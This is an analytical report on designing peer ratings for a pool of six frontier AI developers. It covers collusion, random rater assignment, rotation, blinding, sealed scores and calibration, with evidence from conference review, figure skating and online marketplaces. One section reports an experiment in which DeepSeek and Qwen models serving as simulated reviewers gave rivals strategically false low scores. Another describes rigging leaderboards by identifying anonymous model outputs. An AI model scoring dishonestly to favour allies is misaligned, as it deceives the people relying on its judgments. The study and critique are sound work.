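Neutral raters may not exist among frontier developers. The second rule is more promising for a pool of rivals, but AI developers compete more with some rivals than with others, and these rivalries change as developers enter new markets.

### One liar or a group

Impartial rules protect against a developer that acts alone, but not against developers that trade high scores, because each developer's premium still depends on the scores that others give it. With separate groups, for example, if A and D give each other 10s, each pays $60 million instead of $100 million. In the four-developer example, if A and B each report that the other is half as risky as C and D, each pays $124.5 million instead of $150 million. These trades are also more stable than under the proportional formula, because A no longer saves anything by accepting its partner's high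 score and giving an honest one in return.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of economic systems for AI agents, defines collusion resistance in a way that makes claims about it easier to check. A rule resists collusion up to a given group size and gain if no group of that size or smaller can raise its combined payoff by more than that gain. Under the tariff, a single developer gains nothing from the scores it gives, but a pair of developers that both deserve a 6 can gain $100 million by giving each other 10s.

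No formula based on peer scores can bring both figures down to zero. If a higher score from B lowers A's premium and leaves B's unchanged, A and B together gain when B is lenient. To cancel that gain, the formula would have to charge B as much as A saves, but then B would save money by marking A down. Both figures are zero only if premiums don't depend on the scores.

Alon and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing winners. They require that no two voters can both improve their chances by changing their votes together. Suppose a rule picks one of six developers. If nobody votes, at least two developers each have at most a one-in-five chance of winning. If those two vote for each other, they can't both gain, so one of them, A, still has at most a one-in-five chance. If A then withdraws its vote, its chance stays the same because its own vote can't affect it. A is now the only developer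 with any support, but its chance of winning is still at most one in five, compared with one in six if the winner were picked at random.

*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) treats group manipulation as a problem that existing rules against individual manipulation can't handle. The US National Science Foundation briefly tried having applicants for research grants review each other's proposals, using a method meant to discourage strategic reviews. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a later analysis by Naghizadeh and Liu found that even two applicants working together could do significant harm.

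## Assigning and rotating raters

No formula based on peer scores can stop two developers from gaining by giving each other 10s. But a developer can only favour an ally it is assigned to rate, so drawing raters at random limits how often this can happen. Random draws would almost never pair two allies in a pool of thousands, but they often do in a pool of six, so the designer of a small pool also needs rules about who may rate whom, and for how long.

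### The chance of drawing an ally

Suppose a pool has *N* developers and draws *R* raters for each one from the other *N* − 1, of whom *m* are its allies. Any given rater is an ally with probability *m* ÷ (*N* − 1). A developer's exposure, the expected number of allies among its raters, is therefore

*E* = *Rm* ÷ (*N* − 1)

With six developers, two raters and one ally, exposure is 0.4. The chance that developer B draws at least one ally is one minus the chance that it draws none. B's first rater is not its ally with probability 4/5, and its second is then not its ally with probability 3/4, so B avoids its ally 60% of the time and draws it 40% of the time. If B has two allies, it avoids both with probability 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%, and draws at least one 70% of the time.

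Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Reviews Gate Access* that this chance always lies between 1 − e^(−*E*) and *E*. It can't be higher than *E*, because exposure counts a draw with two allies twice. For the lower limit, suppose the same rater could be drawn more than once. The chance of missing every ally would then be (1 − *m* ÷ (*N* − 1))^*R*, which is never more than e^(−*E*). In a real draw, each outsider drawn leaves the allies a larger share of the remaining candidates, so missing them all is even less likely.

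| Draw | Exposure | Lower limit | Chance of drawing an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 reviewers, four per paper, 19 allies | 0.0076 | 0.76% | 0.76% |
| Six developers, two raters, one ally | 0.4 | 33% | 40% |
| Six developers, three raters, one ally | 0.6 | 45% | 60% |
| Six developers, two raters, two allies | 0.8 | 55% | 70% |

Adding raters doesn't reduce the average advantage B gets from having an ally. An ally that gives B a 10 instead of a 6 raises B's score by two points if there are two raters, and by about 1.3 points if there are three. But B is more likely to draw its ally when there are three, so in both cases the ally raises B's annual score by 0.8 points on average. Only a larger pool of possible raters, or fewer allies, would reduce this. With two raters and one ally, there would have to be 21 developers, including B, for B's chance of drawing its ally to fall to 10%. Adding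 four neutral evaluators to the draw alongside the other five developers would lower that chance to 22%.

### What happens in simulated conferences

Li and colleagues studied machine-learning conferences, where researchers review each other's papers. They ran 6,660 simulated conferences. In the basic version, 500 researchers work in five fields and go through 20 rounds of reviewing. Four reviewers from the same field score each paper with some random error, and the 27% of papers with the highest averages are accepted. The amount of error is realistic. When NeurIPS, one of the largest such conferences, had a second committee judge the same papers in 2021, 23% of decisions changed, compared with 27% in the simulation.

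Reviewers could strategically score a rival's paper two steps too low, for example giving a 3 to a paper worth a 6. Members of a ring could give each other's papers the top score. The organizers checked 1% of false scores and barred the reviewers they caught from submitting papers for two rounds.

In a conference with 10,000 reviewers, members of a 20-person ring had at least one of their 19 allies as a reviewer for only 0.77% of their papers. The ally's top score changed the decision only if the paper was already close to the cutoff, which was true about 31% of the time. The ring got about one extra paper accepted for every 400 it submitted.

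For every 1% of reviews that were false, leniency within rings changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, and harshness changed 0.7%. But harshness made scores a much worse guide to quality, while leniency left the overall correlation almost unchanged. Harshness also became more common when more depended on the scores. Reviewers marked rivals down in 10% of the cases where they could when all authors had the same submission limit, and in 61% when authors with better past scores could submit more. The loss in the total quality of accepted papers rose from 1.5% to 13.5%. A pool whose scores affect both premiums and regulators' decisions may have the same problem.

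Rings also gave reviewers more to gain from harsh scoring. Pushing a good paper off the list gives its place to another paper, and a lone reviewer gains only if that paper is its own. If a ring has *k* members, each with the same number of papers in contention, the place is *k* times as likely to go to a member's paper as to a lone reviewer's, while the risk of being caught stays the same. In the simulations, ring members marked outsiders down 12 to 23 percentage points more often than other reviewers did.

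The pool's arithmetic is similar. If A gives C a 2 instead of a 6, A and its ally B each save $7.7 million. If A and B are already giving each other 10s, they pay lower premiums and have less to save, but they still gain $10.9 million between them. Under the fixed tariff with refunds, which is an impartial rule, A's score for C can't change A's own refund, but it can raise B's by $8.3 million, so a ring restores some of the motive for harshness that the rule was meant to remove.

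### When reviewers choose

Large conferences usually let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, because people do better work on subjects they know. But members of a ring can bid for each other's papers, so a large pool of reviewers no longer protects against them. If the organizers grant each of *m* allies' bids with probability *π*, the chance of drawing an ally is at least 1 − (1 − *π*)^*m*. Granting 10% of bids gave the 20-person ring an ally on 87% of its papers, even among 10,000 reviewers. Granting 30% let the ring get 71% of its papers accepted through false scores. To keep the chance of drawing an ally below 10%, the organizers would have to grant fewer than one in 180 of the ring's bids.

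In a pool of only six developers, random assignment does little to keep allies from rating each other, and granting requests would weaken that protection further. If the pool granted half of all requests to rate a particular developer and filled the remaining places at random, B's chance of drawing its one ally would rise from 40% to 70%.

Li and colleagues also let the simulated researchers form alliances each round. With a limit of five allies, researchers in a field of 100 ended up with 1.4 on average, and the quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.6%. With no limit, they allied with half the field and quality fell by 35%. The same number of allies did less damage in larger fields. With about 100 allies each, quality fell by 18% in a field of 250 but by less than 3% in a field of 1,000. Exposure predicted how much the list of accepted papers differed from the one honest reviewing would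 have produced, and a curve fitted to fields of up to 250 predicted this well for fields of 500 and 1,000. In the field of 1,000, an exposure of about 0.4, the same as one ally in a pool of six, changed 27% of the list.

For 90 further conferences, the researchers replaced the simulated reviewers with language models from two families, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each conference had 50 participants, including two rings of five. When everyone could submit the same number of papers, DeepSeek ring members marked outsiders down in 75% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. The figures for Qwen were 30% and 13%. Ring members had an incentive to do this because they were instructed to count the whole ring's acceptances as their own. But even when instructed to count only their own papers, they did it in 39% of cases for DeepSeek and 26% for Qwen. Simulated reviewers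 that followed the payoffs exactly showed no such effect.

This could matter to a pool because developers would probably use their own models to score each other. It is also a reason not to tell a model which companies are allies. But the experiment was artificial, since its prompts placed the models in an alliance and listed a false low score as a permitted answer. The harm found in the other simulations also did not appear in this one. The accepted papers in DeepSeek's conferences were about 8% more valuable in total when reviewers could mark rivals down than when everyone was honest, perhaps because authors submitted papers more often.

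### Two studies of collusive bidding

In July 2026 the organizers of AAAI, another large AI conference, reported signs that reviewers were coordinating their bids outside its system. They then barred pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers. Two papers from that September examine this kind of collusion in different ways.

Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, found public posts in which strangers offered to bid on each other's papers and return high scores, and they ask why such deals last. Within a single conference the deal should collapse, like a trade of high ratings between two developers that rate each other only once. It survives because there is another deadline every few months, authors always see their reviews, and people in the groups where partners meet remember who cheated.

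In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play 140 reviewers of 100 papers, and ran each simulated conference both with only honest reviewers and with some instructed to collude. Colluding reviewers got at least one partner onto 72% to 77% of the papers they were targeting, compared with 28% to 30% when the same reviewers bid honestly. They scored those papers about two points higher than honest reviewers did, on a scale of 1 to 10, which raised the average of three reviews by about 0.9. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment doesn't measure how many reviewers would choose to collude.

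Both papers find that the harm falls on a few authors and is hard to see in the aggregate results. In Xing and Brian's simulation of 6,000 papers, the most sophisticated colluders pushed out 70 honest papers, while the average quality of accepted work barely changed.

The papers differ most in how often reviewers are assigned an ally's paper without cheating. Among Xing and Brian's 9,000 reviewers, a reviewer who doesn't bid for a partner's paper has a 0.3% chance of getting it. In the much smaller conference that Zhou and colleagues built, the figure is about 20% under honest bidding, because few people know each subject and they tend to review each other anyway. Frontier AI is more like the small conference.

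Xing and Brian also tested the ban on mutual pairs, which reduced the success rate of the simplest bids from 31% to 26% and had almost no effect on chains of three, in which each reviewer favours the next. Most pairs would never have got both assignments, and the ban still allows a favour in one direction. Randomized assignment with a limit on the chance of any particular match did better, cutting the success rate of the strongest strategy from 67% to 31%. It also made it harder for colluders to trust each other, because a partner who never got the paper might have been unlucky or never have bid. A pool that accepts no requests wouldn't get this extra benefit, because an ally there has no bid to withhold and B can usually work out from its scores whether the ally kept its promise.

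### Why six firms are different

The exposure formula holds exactly for a pool of any size, but the percentages from the simulations don't carry over. A false score at a conference usually has no effect because most papers are well above or below the cutoff, whereas every point in the pool changes how the money is divided. Conferences also have thousands of reviewers, most of them strangers. The heads of six AI developers know each other, watch each other's products closely and may already be each other's suppliers or investors, so they wouldn't need a public post to find a partner.

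When collusion rings of several sizes competed in a simulated field of 100, members of rings with five or fewer people did worse than if nobody had colluded, because larger rings took the available places. This result may not apply to a pool of six developers, where a ring of three would make up half the pool.

### Keeping pairs apart

A pool can prevent any two developers from rating each other in the same year. Six developers form 15 pairs, so if each pair can produce only one rating, there are at most 15 ratings, enough for two raters per developer but not three. With three raters each, at least three pairs would have to rate each other. Avoiding mutual ratings therefore conflicts with using the median, which needs three raters to be any better than the average, and with the impartial rule for four or more developers, which needs 24 ratings. In general, a pool with *R* raters per developer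 needs at least 2*R* + 1 members to avoid mutual ratings, so three raters each would require a seventh developer.

A circular order is a simple way to assign raters. The six developers are arranged in a circle alphabetically, and each rates the next two. A rates B and C, B rates C and D, and so on until F rates A and B. When two developers are opposite each other, such as A and D, neither rates the other.

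This leaves chains of three, in which A can favour C, C can favour E and E can favour A. No other arrangement with two raters each would avoid such chains unless some developers rated each other. Suppose A rates B and C, while D and E rate A. B and C can't rate A without creating a mutual pair, and they can't rate D or E without creating a chain of three. B can then rate only C and F, and C can rate only B and F, so B and C must rate each other.

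### Rotation brings the favour back

If the pool draws a new circular order every year, A may rate B one year and B may rate A the next. A can therefore give B a 10 and expect one later. The table compares the possibilities for two allies when everyone deserves a 6, the premium formula is proportional and all other raters are honest. As before, a developer breaks the deal by giving an honest score, and its partner then never favours it again.

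| How the pool assigns A and B | Average yearly saving for each ally | The trade survives if next year's dollar is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| They rate each other every year | $40m | 12 cents |
| Separate random draws every year | $15.1m | 38 cents |
| A new circular order every year | $14.5m | 38 cents |
| The same circular order for ever | Nothing | No trade is possible |

Random assignment cuts the value of a trade by more than half. Also banning mutual pairs reduces it by only another $0.6 million a year, which fits Xing and Brian's finding that the ban does little. With a new random order each year, B has a 40% chance of rating A the year after A favours it, and a 78% chance of doing so at least once within three years. Reversing the circle each year for fairness would make things worse, because B would then be certain to rate A the following year.

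If the rating order never changes, two developers can't trade scores, but a developer also can't retaliate against its rater. Under the proportional formula, A could give B a 2 every year and save $7.7 million each time. Random assignment at least leaves a 40% chance of retaliation. A fixed order therefore makes sense only with an impartial rule, and even then A may want to raise a close competitor's costs.

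### Short terms or long ones

A pool could also keep one order for several years and then draw another. Longer terms make trades harder to sustain, because A has to do B favours for the whole term before B can do anything in return. If A rates B for a four-year term, honest scoring saves A about $9.1 million a year, and B can't withhold favours in response until the next draw. A keeps to the trade only if it values a dollar next year at more than 79 cents today, compared with 38 cents when the order changes every year. Two patient companies might still do so. With ten-year terms the threshold would be about 91 cents, roughly what a dollar next year is worth at an interest rate of 10%.

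Long terms have other advantages. A's engineers would need months to learn how B trains and contains its models, and by their third review they would know which questions B had avoided. Long terms would also expose B's confidential material to fewer competitors. If raters were drawn again every year, all five of B's rivals could eventually see it.

On the other hand, a bad match lasts longer. If one of B's raters always scores a point too low, B pays about $10 million extra a year, or $41 million over a four-year term. Frequent rotation would spread that cost among the developers. Staff who work with B for years may also become reluctant to embarrass people they know, or begin to hope for a job there.

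Recent proposals for AI oversight tend to favor long relationships between developers and evaluators. In September 2026, California's governor asked experts to consider requiring developers to host a designated verification organization on site, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". These evaluators don't sell competing models, though, and a developer would find it much harder to give a rival's staff the same access for years.

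A term of three or four years seems a reasonable compromise for peer raters if the pool also uses an impartial rule. Without such a rule, shorter terms are safer, because under longer ones a developer that marks down a rival would have several years before the rival could rate it in return.

### Who assigns the raters, and who pays them

Developers should not choose their own raters. If A, B and C could choose each other, all three could receive only 10s and pay no premium, leaving D, E and F to pay $200 million each. American accounting firms did choose their reviewers, but two firms could not review each other, which ruled out the simplest trades of favorable reviews.

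The best-known experiment on taking the choice of auditor away from the audited firms took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, which is known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

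Under the old system, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Plants responded to the more accurate reporting by polluting less.

Random assignment, central payment and back-checks were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might have done little if auditors had still depended on the plants for their fees. The auditors had been lenient because they wanted to be hired again, and the reform removed that motive. A developer assigned at random and paid from a central fund has no client to please either, but unlike the auditors, it competes with the company it rates and gains when that company does badly.

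The experts advising California's governor recommended in November 2026 that the state consider having its officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing that October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The experts also want the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that aren't independent enough.

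AI companies would apparently still pay their auditors under the proposal, since the experts suggest a surcharge on those fees. If so, the proposal includes Gujarat's central assignment of auditors but not its central payment. An auditor that can't lose a client might still hope for a bigger contract or quicker payment.

State assignment is also only something to "consider", while Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents independent testing itself as a requirement, covering training, development and deployment. Existing law sets up independent verification organizations from 1 January 2027, but under a voluntary framework, according to a California State Senate press release. Compulsory testing would require new legislation, which lawmakers can propose once they return on 7 December.

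California has independent auditors in mind, but a public office could draw peer raters in the same way. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could also draw them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it. The other members of a six-developer pool might reasonably object to a body that three competitors had created and staffed.

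A draw that anyone could check would reduce fears of favoritism. The pool could announce its method and a date in advance, then take its random numbers from a public lottery held on that date. Nobody at the Standards Authority or in a state office could then steer a friendly rater toward a particular developer.

The pool should pay raters a fixed fee from its own funds, whatever score they give. If the developer being rated paid the rater directly, it could offer a higher fee in return for a lenient score. If the rater covered the cost itself, it would save money by doing a superficial review. At $2 million each, twelve reviews would cost $24 million, or 4% of what the pool collects.

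Allowing only developers with good scores to rate others would give the current leaders a way to stay ahead by scoring rivals harshly. When Li and colleagues allowed only authors with accepted papers to review, those who could review at the start got about 10% more papers accepted per round than the rest once harsh scoring was possible. When everyone was honest, the two groups did almost equally well.

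Objections to particular raters also need limits. B should be able to object to a rater that is suing it, for example. But if B can reject any one rater without giving a reason, it will reject one that isn't its ally, raising its chance of drawing its ally from 40% to 50%. If B has two allies and can reject two of the other three developers, it is certain to draw at least one ally. The pool should require a reason for every objection and let whoever runs the draw decide whether the reason is good enough.

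## Hiding identities and releasing scores together

A lottery that anyone can check stops favouritism in the draw, but it also lets B see who is about to rate it. B could then approach the rater beforehand or blame it afterwards. A pool could keep raters' names secret and control when developers see their scores. People often call any such arrangement "blind", although the word covers three different measures.

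Blind evaluation can hide either the developer being rated or the rater. If developer A scores a set of answers without knowing whose model wrote them, it can't single out its closest competitor for a harsh score or find the ally to which it promised a 10. If developer B sees its scores but not who gave them, it can't punish an honest critic and has trouble checking whether an ally kept a promise. A pool can also seal the scores until every rater has submitted, then release them all at once. Everyone may still know who rates whom, but B can't wait to see what A gave it before deciding what to give A.

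### Can a rater recognize a rival's model?

Hiding the rated developer's identity works only if A can't guess it. The closest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The leaderboard has also included private models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traced 64 of 78 such models (82%) to ten companies.

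Other research on cheating at such leaderboards also finds that their anonymity is weak. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) concludes that a program can tell whether a particular model wrote an anonymous answer. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports identifying the models behind answers from the real site, though only among three models. *InterPol* (2026) describes a hypothetical developer that cheats to raise its own model's ranking, which is close to A's position in a pool.

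The 82% may not hold in a pool. The pool's staff could delete names and other giveaways before A saw the answers, which should make recognition harder. But A's engineers study these products as part of their job, and A has only five rivals to choose from, so even a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

A also doesn't need to recognize every answer. Suppose A correctly identifies the source of only 40% of the answers B's model wrote, and spreads its wrong guesses evenly over the other four rivals. If all 100 answers in a set come from B, A will attribute about 40 to B and about 15 to each of the others. As long as its mistakes on different answers are unrelated, A will identify the set correctly more than 99% of the time.

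The pool can make this harder by shuffling answers from several developers and having A grade them one at a time. If A tries to take four points off everything B wrote, it will mark down 40% of B's answers and, say, 15% of everyone else's by mistake. B then loses 1.6 points on average and the others lose 0.6. But a rater who sees isolated answers may miss a problem that only shows up across a long conversation or several tests.

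Hiding names works less well against leniency toward allies than against harshness toward enemies, because an ally wants A to recognize it and can help A do so. Some raters also score harshly without knowing whose work they are rating, as in the art exhibition experiment. Every model that A rates belongs to a competitor, so hiding names removes only the extra gain from hurting a particular rival. A can still save on its own premium by scoring harshly, so the pool also needs an impartial rule to remove that saving.

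### Reviews of the company can't be blind

Neutral staff can partly blind test results by running the common tests and passing on only the answers, but this still rules out some useful work. A can't spend two weeks looking for new jailbreaks, adapting to what it finds, without getting a good idea of whose model it is attacking. A also can't ask B how to set up B's tools, though the staff could ask on A's behalf.

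B's identity is harder to hide in a review of its security and management. Raters have to read internal incident reports, ask who can copy the model's weights and talk to the people who can stop a release, so A's staff will know which company they are visiting. Deleting names from the documents would hardly help, because three well-chosen yes-or-no facts are enough to tell five companies apart. These might include whether a company publishes its models' weights and whether it owns its data centres.

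The pool should therefore score the two parts separately. Suppose each counts for half, and B deserves a 6 on both. Even if blinding works perfectly on the test answers, A can see B's name when it scores security and management. If A gives B a 2 on that part, A's overall score for B is 4, and B pays $120 million instead of $100 million. That is about half the damage A could do by giving B a 2 overall.

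### Anonymous judges in figure skating

Figure skating once hid which judge gave which mark, but later went back to naming the judges. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge admitted that she had inflated a Russian pair's marks under pressure from her own federation, in exchange for Russian support in the ice dancing. She later retracted the admission (Liu and Shen, 2026, *Taste or Strategy?*). The International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's governing body, then made the marks anonymous, among other changes to its judging system.

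*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2014) describes a dilemma in anonymous judging. The International Skating Union wanted anonymity to disrupt collusion among judges. A judge who can't prove how she voted has a harder time selling her vote, and her federation can't punish her for an honest mark it can't trace to her. But the same secrecy prevents most outsiders from checking whether a judge is biased.

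The secrecy seems to have backfired. Zitzewitz compared 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, when the judges' identities were public, with later ones, including 23 events from 2002 to 2004. He told Science News, in *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, that secret voting had further increased judges' favouritism toward skaters from their own countries. The ISU changed other rules too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of anonymity. With the votes secret, outsiders could see whether skaters did better with a compatriot on the panel, but not whether the extra points came from that judge or from the others.

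It is also uncertain how much vote trading there was to disrupt. In earlier work, Zitzewitz had found that judges favoured skaters from their colleagues' countries. Liu and Shen looked for the same pattern in ten seasons of named marks. Once they accounted for differences in performance quality, the effect on total scores fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. A smaller effect remained in the marks for artistry and skating skills, but it could reflect courtesy rather than trading. However, their data begin in 2016, and trading may have been more common before then.

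The ISU ended anonymity that year, saying that this made it possible "to trace not only the quality of judging, but also any bias". Reporters soon began tracing bias themselves. BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* covered more than 1,600 performances up to December 2017 and found that judges gave skaters from their own countries an average advantage of 3.4 points.

Liu and Shen found that in the first two seasons with named judges, judges marked their compatriots higher than the rest of the panel did by 2.43% of a scale set at roughly the best score in that kind of event. This fell to 1.92% over the next two seasons and to 1.44% from 2021/22 on. The first drop came after the ISU suspended two judges for bias at the 2018 Olympics and required a commission to report suspected national bias at every competition, but the marking scale also changed at the same time. The second drop coincided with stricter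 statistical screening and another suspension.

Bias was therefore highest just after the names came back, and it fell as the ISU began to use them. Liu and Shen have no comparable figure for the anonymous years, so they can't say what effect naming judges had on its own. Someone had to know who gave each mark before the ISU could suspend anyone, but the public didn't need to know. Zitzewitz wanted every judge's scores published, while John Emerson, a statistician at Yale, suggested to Science News that an external review board couldn't be worse than the system at the time.

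Without such checks, the sport would depend on its scoring formula to limit bias. The formula is a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme marks and averages the rest. Liu and Shen calculate that on a panel of nine, about 97% of a typical judge's bias toward a compatriot remains after trimming. A moderately biased mark is often not the most extreme on the panel, so it still counts toward the average.

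### What a hidden rater can get away with

The same dilemma appears in a pool of six. If A gives B a 2 and B knows it, B has a 40% chance of being randomly assigned to rate A the following year and can retaliate then. If B doesn't know which of its five rivals gave the score and picks one at random to retaliate against, the chance that it picks A and is assigned to rate it is only 8%.

An honest A that found serious faults needs this protection, but a dishonest A gets it too. The threat of retaliation was one of the few things that might have stopped a dishonest A. A saves $7.7 million with the false 2 and should now expect to lose only about $3 million later.

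In practice B will have clues. If A's staff visited, B knows who its two raters were, and the pool can hide only which of them gave the 2. B then guesses right half the time, and the chance of retaliation is 20%, which is where A breaks even on premiums. B may also recognize a rater from its written reasons, so the pool's staff should combine both raters' reasons into one document in their own words. A wrong guess also does harm, because B will probably suspect its fiercest competitor and may punish a company that scored it fairly.

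Hiding the rater's identity does less to prevent collusion, because A can show B the form it submitted. The pool can make this proof worthless by letting raters change their scores in private until the deadline. B would then know that A could show it a 10 in the morning and replace it with a 6 in the afternoon.

The French judge's case suggests hiding scores from the rater's own employer as well. Her federation supposedly pressured her, and in a pool, managers who want a rival marked down would be the ones pressuring engineers. If A's engineers sent their scores directly to neutral staff, their managers would have to take the engineers' word for what scores they gave. This secrecy would be hard to enforce inside a company that can read its employees' email, but it would give an honest engineer some protection.

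The list of raters must stay secret, and nobody must be able to rig the draw that picks them. The pool could combine the public lottery numbers with a secret number it had given an auditor beforehand. Developers then couldn't work out the assignments, but the auditor could still check that the staff hadn't chosen them.

### Sealed feedback on eBay and Airbnb

Online marketplaces have tested sealed scores far more thoroughly than any safety scheme has. Until 2007, an eBay buyer and seller could each rate the other after a sale, and the site posted each rating immediately. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) studied about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 and found strong signs that sellers waited for the buyer to rate first and then gave a similar rating in return.

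The correlation between buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. If the two sides had judged each other independently, the correlation should have been the same in either order. When both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Half of the sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own did so in less than a day.

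Buyers could anticipate this, and many unhappy buyers apparently said nothing. In a sample of American sales, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were problematic in this sense, whereas Dellarocas and Wood, cited by Bolton and colleagues, estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions.

Two other sites already sealed their ratings. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, which revealed ratings only after 21 days, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were problematic, though Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that this might reflect worse sellers or slower post. RentACoder, where companies hired programmers, offers a better comparison because it switched from open to sealed ratings in 2005 and otherwise stayed much the same. Sealing made the two sides' ratings more independent, with their correlation falling from an average of 0.62 over the last 15 months of open ratings to 0.21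 over the first 21 months of sealed ones. Average ratings did not change significantly.

Bolton and colleagues worried that sealed ratings would discourage people from leaving any, since a seller could no longer win praise by giving it first. Programmers on RentACoder did receive fewer ratings after the change, though the companies that hired them received slightly more. eBay instead kept the old ratings and let buyers add detailed ones that sellers couldn't respond to. A liability pool can avoid a drop in ratings more easily, because it can require every rater to submit a score.

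Before 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as a guest or host submitted it. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) describes an experiment in which Airbnb compared this with hiding each review until both sides had written one. Hidden reviews were also released once two weeks had passed since checkout, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*. Hiding reviews reduced both retaliation and returned favours, and ratings fell as a result. People also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other side had said.

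More honest reviews did not obviously help the market. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin writes that he and his colleagues detected no effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. A pool might see a larger effect, since its scores directly determine what developers pay, but the result is a reason not to assume that less retaliation improves safety.

### Why sealing doesn't stop revenge the following year

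A guest and a host usually deal with each other once, and neither can change its review after the site reveals both, so they have little chance to retaliate. But A and B will still be in the same pool next year. B learns on release day that A gave it a 2, or at least that somebody did, and can retaliate in the next round. Allies can also keep trading lenient scores, because they can check their scores after each release and decide whether to continue.

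Sealing matters most where pairs rate each other in the same year. A pool of six that bans such pairs already prevents most revenge within a round. But the impartial rule for four or more developers needs 24 ratings, and six developers form only 15 pairs, so at least nine pairs would have to rate each other every year. Without sealing, whichever developer in a pair went second would have the advantage, and both might wait until the last minute.

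Sealing scores also helps when nobody can retaliate. If the regulator acts on any average below 7, and A sees that B's other rater has given an 8, A knows that a 5 is just low enough to make the regulator act. If the scores were sealed, A would have to guess.

Skating judges seem to use this sort of information. The sport announces scores after each performance, so a judge knows whether her compatriot is still in contention when a later rival skates. Liu and Shen find that, in the second part of a competition, judges marked down such rivals by about 0.26% of the scale while the compatriot was in contention, but did not mark them down once the compatriot was out of contention. The effect is small for one judge, but a skater often faces several judges with the same incentive.

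Judges favored compatriots more when they had not yet seen the other skaters, though. Where the starting order was random, judges gave a compatriot who skated first an advantage of 1.99% of the scale, compared with 1.29% for one who skated last. Liu and Shen suggest that judges scoring the first skater don't know how many extra points will be enough. Sealed scores could likewise lead A to give B a 3 when, knowing the other scores, A would have given a 5 or not lowered the score at all. The 3 does more harm than the 5, but it is also much easier to notice.

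B's right to reply to a draft score means that it sees A's score before release. If B can still change its own score for A at that point, it can still retaliate. The pool should therefore send out drafts only after every rater has submitted its scores. After that, a rater should be able to change a score only to correct an error that the rated developer has pointed out, and neutral staff should check that the change matches the error.

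### Who may know what, and when

A neutral body has to know every identity so that it can match answers to models, pass on replies and notice if developer A is always harsh toward the same rival. It would also be the obvious place for a leak, so staff on loan from the developers shouldn't have access to the list of names.

Delaying publication of the raters' names protects the raters less than one might expect. At an interest rate of 10%, losing $38.5 million five years from now is equivalent to losing about $24 million today. Under the arrangement in the table, developers therefore never learn the names unless a formal investigation needs them.

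| Information | Rater | Rated developer | Everyone else | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose model wrote the test answers | Never officially | From the start | Never | From the start |
| Who scored the test answers | Knows only its own part | Never | Never | From the start |
| Who reviews a company's security and management | From the start | From the start, because staff visit | Never officially | From the start |
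| Which rater gave which score | Knows only its own scores | Never | Never | When the rater submits |
| Draft scores and combined reasons | Never, apart from its own | After every rater has submitted | Never | As raters submit |
| Final average scores | On release day | On release day | The regulator and other developers on release day; the public if the pool publishes scores | Before release |

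## Checking scores against an independent panel

Once all the sealed scores are in, the pool's neutral staff can usually tell a strict rater from an unsafe developer by looking for patterns, and they may spot two developers that favour each other. But they can't tell from these patterns whether everyone's scores are too high. To check that, they need a calibration panel that has no stake in the scores and rates some of the same cases again.

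### What the scores show on their own

Think of each score as a sum of four parts:

score = quality of the rated developer + severity of the rater + pair term + noise

Severity is negative for a strict rater and positive for a generous one. The pair term is the amount a rater adds or subtracts for one developer, beyond its usual severity. Noise is random error. Reciprocal leniency between A and B should appear as two positive pair terms, one in each direction, and harshness toward a single rival as one negative pair term.

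Suppose six developers each rate the other five, and all deserve a 6. C is strict and takes a point off every score it gives. A and B give each other 10s, and D gives E a 2. All other scores are honest, and there is no noise. The table shows each score, followed by the pair term that the staff would estimate by least squares, which chooses the qualities and severities that fit the scores most closely.

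| Rater | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 (+2.2) | 6 (−0.8) | 6 (−0.6) | 6 (0.0) | 6 (−0.8) |
| B | 10 (+2.2) | – | 6 (−0.8) | 6 (−0.6) | 6 (0.0) | 6 (−0.8) |
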